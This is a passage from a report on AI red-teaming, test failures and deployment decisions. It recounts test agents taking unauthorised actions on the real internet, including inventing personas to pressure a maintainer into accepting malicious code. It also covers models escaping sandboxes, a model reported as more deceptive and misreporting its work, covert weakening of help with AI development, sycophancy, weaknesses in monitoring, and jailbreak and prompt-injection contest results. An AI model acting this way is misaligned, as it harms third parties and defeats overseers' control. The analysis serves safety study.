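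### Who does the attacking?

In-house teams know the system best and can start early. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. But these testers work for the company that wants to release the product, and Feffer and colleagues suspect that some internal teams would never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend that, but they usually have no power to block a release themselves.

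Outside experts are most useful when testing requires specialist knowledge. Another AI model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but it takes a biologist to judge whether advice about a virus would work. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Public contests attract many more people, with more varied ideas, but participants who are short of time look for easy successes. Feffer and colleagues found that some crowds kept attacking the same weak spots, so risks that took more work to test could go unexamined.

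Automated attackers are programs, often language models, that write and vary thousands of attempts to make a system fail. Microsoft built one called PyRIT and offers it for free. These tools help teams estimate how often a fault occurs, but they tend to test for the kinds of fault their makers had in mind. Real attackers can use automation too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, announced an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems.

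Government institutes such as AISI have no product to sell, and companies sometimes let them switch off filters that the public can't. But AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, so it still depends on the companies' cooperation.

### What do 3,000 clean trials rule out?

A test in which nothing goes wrong proves much less than one in which the system fails. A failure proves that the system can fail in that way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about abilities: a test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test.

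If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same calculation as for the 27 faces in the *Gender Shades* audit. For small *p*, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean trials.

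An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The top row shows a failure rate just low enough that 3,000 trials without a failure do not rule it out. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once.

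Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Neither assumption holds for an attacker who adapts. If exactly one of 1,000 phrasings of a forbidden request works, and it works every time, someone who picks phrasings at random has a 0.1% chance per attempt and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who rules out each phrasing that fails is certain to succeed by the thousandth attempt. Anyone who reads the successful phrasing on a forum will succeed on the first. The system is the same in all three cases, but its failure rate depends on how the attacker chooses phrasings, so a tester can't measure a single rate for it.

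The formulas can also overstate the risk. If none of the 1,000 phrasings works, an attacker gains nothing by trying them again. But a tester who has tried 300 without success can't tell whether any of the others would work. The figure of 3/*n* applies to further trials drawn from the same source as the test, and a determined attacker's attempts come from a different source.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety if the testers had a smaller budget than a real attacker would. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers match their effort to the attacker they have in mind and report the number of attempts and the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which is cheap for a criminal who expects to make thousands. The playbook also cites an AISI test of hacking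 ability in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved models' performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was a lower bound on the models' ability.

A model may also notice that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its abilities by suggesting that high scores might stop its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison cases.

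### Two public contests

In August 2023 more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The design favoured breadth. Participants could only send messages to the models, and according to Feffer and colleagues, such crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, with people at live events limited to one task. That is enough time to find careless faults but seldom enough to build a difficult attack. The event showed that a crowd could be organised to test models, but its results are little evidence of how well the models would have withstood experts.

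In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with AISI to test agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act as well as talk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 invented workplaces, with simulated tools so that nobody could get hurt. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. An automated judge decided whether an agent had broken its rules, and participants could appeal to human experts.

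Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million red-teaming attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers also report an average success rate of 12.7%, which they calculated per session with an agent rather than per attempt. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know what the testers counted to interpret a success rate.

Every model broke its rules repeatedly. Attacks made in conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks hidden in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1%. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for attacks in conversation and 36.8% for hidden ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use agents, because much of their purpose is to read emails and web pages.

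The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per goal, the attacks achieved between 20% and 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they achieved nearly all of them on most models. This is close to what independent attempts would produce, since a 20% chance per attempt becomes 89% after ten. But these attacks had all worked on some model before, so the figures describe a well-informed attacker.

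Attacks that worked on the strongest models also tended to work on the weaker ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's without warning. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

If every system eventually breaks, a pass or fail can't show whether safeguards are improving. The effort testers need to break a system is more informative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak in each system, meaning a single attack that makes a model answer many different harmful requests, in this case about the misuse of biology.

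The testers broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

This is probably the best published evidence that work on safeguards is effective, but it compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found the same systems much easier to break on other subjects, and some recent systems could be broken with simple attacks that anyone could look up. Models whose weights are public are even harder to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't send out a fix. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. An attack that takes seven hours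 of an expert's time would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

More capable models are not automatically safer. Using data from the 2025 contest, AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk, attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' spending on particular defences, such as separate programs that check for harmful conversations. A company could therefore improve its safeguards without waiting for a better model, but its next model could also be more capable and have worse safeguards.

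Experts were still bypassing AI safeguards in 2026. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests and used OpenAI's coding tool to build software that applied it automatically.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and officials offer it as the answer to every worry about AI. Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times but left open who should do it, how, and what should happen afterwards.

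Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON. All six found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold a model. Organisers published examples of what they had found for only half of the exercises, and the full cost for none. Companies often said so little about their fixes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the faults had been dealt with. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 covered only harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data.

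The finding about releases is weaker than it sounds. A contest at a conference was unlikely to stop a release, and a company that abandoned a model after a bad test might not have published the test. Some later releases did change after tests, but six exercises from public reports can't show how often tests affect releases. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also see some value in red-teaming because, in every case, it found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want companies to say what they tested, what they left out, what the testing cost and what they fixed.

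Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test AI systems at Microsoft, answer a different part of the criticism. They say that people misjudge red-teaming when they treat it as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that gives every model a score. A red team can look for new harms, while a benchmark can measure only those that someone has already defined. They also say that no one can make a system perfectly secure, so the aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. They write that the work "will never be complete", so on this view a red team is doing its job when it keeps finding faults.

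That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reporting. The paper covers more than 100 products and describes five cases in detail, but it explains how Microsoft fixed the fault in only one of them. In that case, the company replaced an outdated piece of video software and cut its network access. The paper gives no total for faults found or repaired. Its writers all work at Microsoft and may not be free to publish more, but readers have to take their word that the products became safer.

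AISI's evidence is better because AISI measured the defences. It also says that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and that it helped to fix critical ones. This is close to the complete cycle that Feffer and colleagues ask for. However, AISI is describing its own success, and the companies' new filters may have contributed more to the 40-fold increase than any red team did.

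*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. A red team in the older, military sense would question the whole plan, including whether to build the system. Few companies are likely to invite that, but the criticism also applies to smaller questions, such as who can stop a test when an alarm goes off.

### Are outsiders allowed to attack a model?

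Researchers who attack a model outside a contest may not have the permission that contestants have. Feffer and colleagues describe how researchers extracted some of ChatGPT's training text, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it. The new terms may do little to deter criminals, but researchers who test whether the fix worked now risk losing their accounts.

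Criminal prosecution is a more distant risk. Accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime under American law, but in 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. This policy helps, but it isn't law and doesn't prevent a company from suing. It was also written for security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers or bad medical advice.

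In 2024 a group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, promising not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting what they find responsibly. The strongest objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. The proposal deals with this partly through rules of conduct, such as giving the company notice before publishing, and partly by letting independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance.

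Companies can also invite attacks and pay for the successful ones, as software firms have long done through bug bounties. But the company chooses which faults it will pay for, and it may leave out the ones that would embarrass it most.

The usual rules for reporting software flaws don't fit AI perfectly. A researcher normally tells the manufacturer, waits for the repair and then publishes. But an attack on a language model may work on several companies' models, and there may be no complete repair. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far ordinary cybersecurity methods could be adapted to AI safeguards.

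None of these protections covers damage to other people. A company can authorize attacks on its own model, but it can't consent for a stranger whose website the model attacks during the test. Before 2026 this concern was mostly theoretical.

### When tests reached real people

On July 28, 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had asked AI agents to break into a simulated computer network. They had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

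AISI found that agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. However, it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert rather than because of any technical barrier.

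Ten runs out of 122 don't establish a failure rate of 8%, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. The runs were also supposed to be separate trials, but they affected one another. That agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and according to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

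AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, much as OpenAI's agents had faced impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents in other runs broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need instructions on this. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for those models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

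The security company Irregular had a different accident while testing OpenAI's models. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The invented target shared its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real one and used login details it found there. The model was following its instructions as it interpreted them. Disconnecting the test system from the internet would have prevented the break-in, but better behaviour by the model probably would not have. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April.

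AISI and Irregular had tested models with weakened safeguards and relied on a boundary that was missing or faulty. OpenAI had done the same before the Hugging Face break-in.

The testers have since changed their methods. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began a guide to running such tests safely. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester should stop.

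These changes are sensible, and most are ordinary precautions that fast-improving models had made urgent. But a safer test may be less realistic, so a clean result from it would prove less. An agent without internet access, for example, can't show what it would do online. AISI has shown one way to reduce this problem. In September it reported on a test, run in simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs are built from) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test revealed dangerous behaviour without exposing any real maintainer to it, though it can't establish whether Astra would behave the same way if it knew the targets were real.

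## When have test results changed a decision to deploy?

OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra by the time AISI published its findings on the model. A test can change a release only if the result arrives in time and someone with authority acts on it. The table below lists 15 decisions since 2018 that followed a known fault or a warning of danger. Each was a decision to release, restrict, change or withdraw an AI system, or to pause its training.

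In 12 of the 15 cases, the main source is the company that made the decision. OpenAI gave its reasons for delaying Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) and for stopping some of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It explained an update that it released and then withdrew in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic's account of its decisions comes mostly from its own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

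| System | Date | Who found the fault or danger | Remedy | Decision | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis (IBM, Microsoft, Face++) | 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru | Audit | Companies released new versions | The auditors, IBM and Microsoft |
| Face recognition for police (IBM, Microsoft, Amazon) | June 2020 | Outside researchers | Audits, then street protests | Companies stopped or paused police sales | The companies |
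| Epic's sepsis model | 2022 | Hospital researchers | Audit | Epic overhauled the model | STAT |
| Cruise's driverless cars | October 2023 | California's regulator, after a crash | None | Regulator suspended the permit; Cruise recalled its software | California DMV |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | Hands-on testing | OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it | OpenAI |
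| Early version of Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Apollo Research | Outside red-teaming | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability | Anthropic released it only to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Amazon researchers | Outside red-teaming | US government imposed export controls; Anthropic suspended access | Anthropic |
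| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Readers of the system card | Disclosure | Anthropic made the limits visible | Anthropic |
| Main model in the Hugging Face break-in | Summer 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | None | OpenAI deactivated it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models in training | August 2026 | OpenAI | Tests of hacking ability, after the break-in | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI |
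| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Tests of hacking ability | OpenAI delayed it and restricted its cyber features | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models in training | September 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring | OpenAI paused training for 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Internal safety tests | OpenAI dropped the October release | OpenAI |
| New Claude models | November 2026 | Anthropic | Tests of misuse filters | Anthropic paused general release | Amodei |

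### A threshold set before the test

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after internal tests. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules.

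Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests that experts ran against a hardened browser, Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

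By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This is the clearest example in the table of a test leading to a decision, because the threshold existed before the result and the result was inconvenient for OpenAI.

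But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it announced in August were stricter, but the company could also loosen its rules in the middle of a release.

OpenAI released Astra despite other unfavourable results, including its own finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The company called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Yet AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release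 over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations, but OpenAI's announcement on September 1 gave customers only the favourable one.

### The model that did not meet the bar

On September 28 OpenAI said that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) or shelved it (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

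A plausible cause, based on Mint's account, is that OpenAI had reduced what Jain called "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult. A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to ignore its limits. The ExploitGym agents had caused trouble in a similar way when they kept working on impossible tasks.

Outsiders know little about the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the earlier version on two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which ones. Without knowing the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether the next model will face the same standard.

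OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when it had reason to appear careful. Its developer conference was also the next day, which gave it a reason to have something new to sell. Because these incentives conflict, the timing is weak evidence of why OpenAI made the decision. The decision probably hurt its business only moderately, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

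### Why did Anthropic suspend Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

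After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The government cited national security and the danger that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

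The suspension therefore resulted directly from a government order, which followed a red-teaming result. Anthropic had not concluded that its model was unsafe. It said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. It still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

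Anthropic has an interest in calling the finding minor. But if its comparison is right, the government took a product used worldwide offline for over two weeks because of a false alarm that revealed almost nothing about Fable 5 in particular. Trying the same attack on older models before acting would be a simple precaution. Anthropic, Amazon and others are now drafting a scale for jailbreaks, and its first criterion is how much more an attack lets someone do than existing tools allow.

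Anthropic itself disclosed another fault in Fable 5. According to the system card, the model would recognise requests about developing advanced language models and quietly give less effective help. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over this policy, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. This was the fastest correction in the table, probably because the people who read the system card were also the customers whose work was affected.

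### When testers said it felt "slightly off"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which someone posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

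Before launching the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares their reactions. The update did well, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, according to the company's own review, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The company weighed the testers' unease against the A/B results and launched the update.

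ISPR's *Perils of presence* reproduces a commentary arguing that OpenAI overrode its experts in favour of a wider group of users who were more enthusiastic. It did, but the experts' warning was hard to use. OpenAI had asked them to look at tone and style without telling them to watch for sycophancy, and a manager can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix or how bad the problem is.

The A/B test was more to blame. People tend to like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could well score higher, and adding users or running the trial longer would not have fixed that. It would have been better to ask people a week later whether the advice had been good, or to have someone else judge it.

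OpenAI released the update despite testers' doubts and withdrew it because of users' reactions. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. OpenAI may have acted on that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, since two of the model's failings were in how it reported its work to users and how closely it followed instructions.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

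Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, publicly or to its own staff, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025. It attributed most of the behaviour to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, said it had since reduced that willingness, and released a later version.

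It is unclear whether the outside assessor stopped a dangerous release, because Anthropic may never have intended to release that version and said its own tests had shown similar problems. The system card also contained no Apollo test of the final model, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the fault was mostly gone. Still, few companies had published such blunt advice about their own product, and this case is in the table only because Anthropic chose to do so.

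### Pausing the training instead of the release

After a model in testing broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It cited both the break-in and early results on Astra's hacking ability, but did not say how much each had counted. According to Fortune (2026), it has also deactivated the unreleased model that played the main part in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

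The new monitoring soon led to another pause. On September 20 a research model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was far quicker than in July, but still a long time to leave an agent running after it had bypassed a restriction.

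OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the same kind of environment. In a statement printed in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents used previously unknown software flaws and its own configuration mistakes to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and resumed training on October 1. Red-teaming gave OpenAI a list of things to fix before the restart, though it did not cause the pause.

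The public learned of the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood described several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

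Anthropic announced two delays on November 30, and some coverage merged them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a release. But the passage from Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) shows that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the move.

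The other delay did follow from a finding. Anthropic judged that its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models, so it paused the general release of new models. It also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues for doubting all this because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The company had joined the stock market 11 days before the essay and had released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before that. But even this critic believes there was some delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed in October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false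 statement in it carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to check the dates.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, as Semafor summarises the old rule. The new policy has no such requirement. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead" over its rivals, or strong evidence that all of them were taking robust precautions, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

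The change rests on a serious argument that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. But the new conditions may almost never apply. Amodei himself writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whoever decides could count a two-month lead as significant or as negligible.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this delay is the longest in the table and began in the month Anthropic dropped its pledge.

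Anthropic chose each of these delays, which shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But a promise is meant for times when the company would rather not keep it. These delays can't show what Anthropic would do if a delay threatened its position and its leaders thought the risk was small.

### What the police moratoria owed to the audits

In June 2020, 28 months after the *Gender Shades* audit was published, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft changed their policies on face recognition within four days of one another. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law regulating it.

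The companies' decisions came after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25 and large protests against police racism followed. The error rates had not changed. Amazon had disputed the second audit when it appeared in January 2019 and kept offering its software to the police for another 17 months. Microsoft said it was not selling to American police departments anyway, so its promise meant giving up little business.

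The protests almost certainly decided the timing. The audits probably still mattered, because they gave campaigners, journalists and legislators a specific fault to cite instead of a general suspicion of the technology. An audit may therefore go unused for years before it affects a decision, and a study that followed companies for only a year would record it as a failure.

### What can 15 cases prove?

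These cases show that a test result can delay or restrict a commercially valuable system, but not how often this happens. Suppose two companies each review 20 models. The first finds serious faults in two and delays both. The second finds serious faults in ten, delays two of those and releases the other eight. If each company announces only its delays, their public records will look the same.

GPT-4o is in the table because its fault became obvious to millions of people within days, and OpenAI had to explain what it had known. If a company had released a model despite a warning and it did no visible harm, the public would probably never have found out. The table must therefore undercount ignored warnings. It may also undercount heeded ones, since a developer that fixes a model before launch does not need to tell anyone.

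We also can't observe the release that would otherwise have happened. Companies postpone products for many reasons, and safety is a more attractive one to announce than a shortage of computing power or a model that isn't very good. A restricted release can also make a product look more desirable. Governments have mixed motives too, since an export order can assert control over a company as well as protect the public. The stated reasons may still be true, but a delay is stronger evidence when the company set the standard beforehand, published the result and lost something by waiting. GPT-6 Astra comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

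Six of the 15 decisions resulted at least partly from the developers' own tests and monitoring, and all six date from 2026. Some of these tests were red-teaming and others were fixed benchmarks. Two decisions resulted from outside red-teaming, but in one the government acted on a finding that Anthropic considers trivial. In the other, Anthropic may already have known about the fault.

Audits account for three of the cases, all involving older, narrower systems that outsiders could test without much help from the maker. No outside audit in the table delayed the release of a leading language model. This is partly because the first agreements for embedded assessors date from the autumn of 2026, and partly because an assessor with four days before a launch has little chance of stopping it.

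Fail-safe design does not appear as a cause either, unsurprisingly, since it gives managers no findings to weigh. Companies did use their delays to build more fail-safes, such as OpenAI's sandboxes and shutdown rules.

No decision in the table was based on an explanation shown to users, and none is publicly known to have been based on interpretability, though interpretability may have played a part that the public accounts leave out. OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that read a model's activations, much like the probes that Google DeepMind tested, and sends anything suspicious to more thorough checks. If one of those classifiers raised the alert on September 20, a tool that reads a model's internals helped to stop the training of OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days.

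## Do audits, labels and test reports raise public confidence?

A test that delays a dangerous release protects people even if they never hear about it, but it can raise their confidence only if they hear about it and believe what they hear. Pollsters have asked people which safeguards they want, and researchers have tested whether seeing labels and audit results changes their trust. There is much less evidence about what people do after seeing them.

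### What people tell pollsters

On September 30, 2026, a day after President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord, a poll suggested that most Americans wanted something stricter. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's Arabic news report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that these respondents wanted to make companies comply even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

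Other American polls found similar majorities. Gallup reports that 72% want independent experts to run safety tests. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. The institute is an advocacy group, but its result is consistent with the other polls.

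Americans agree less about who should be in charge. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them together, so some people must have chosen both. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

People also express milder preferences when they have to make trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options with randomly combined features and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The options were proposals for regulating AI that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments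 or companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Their preference for government over company authority was about a quarter as large and did not hold in every country. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

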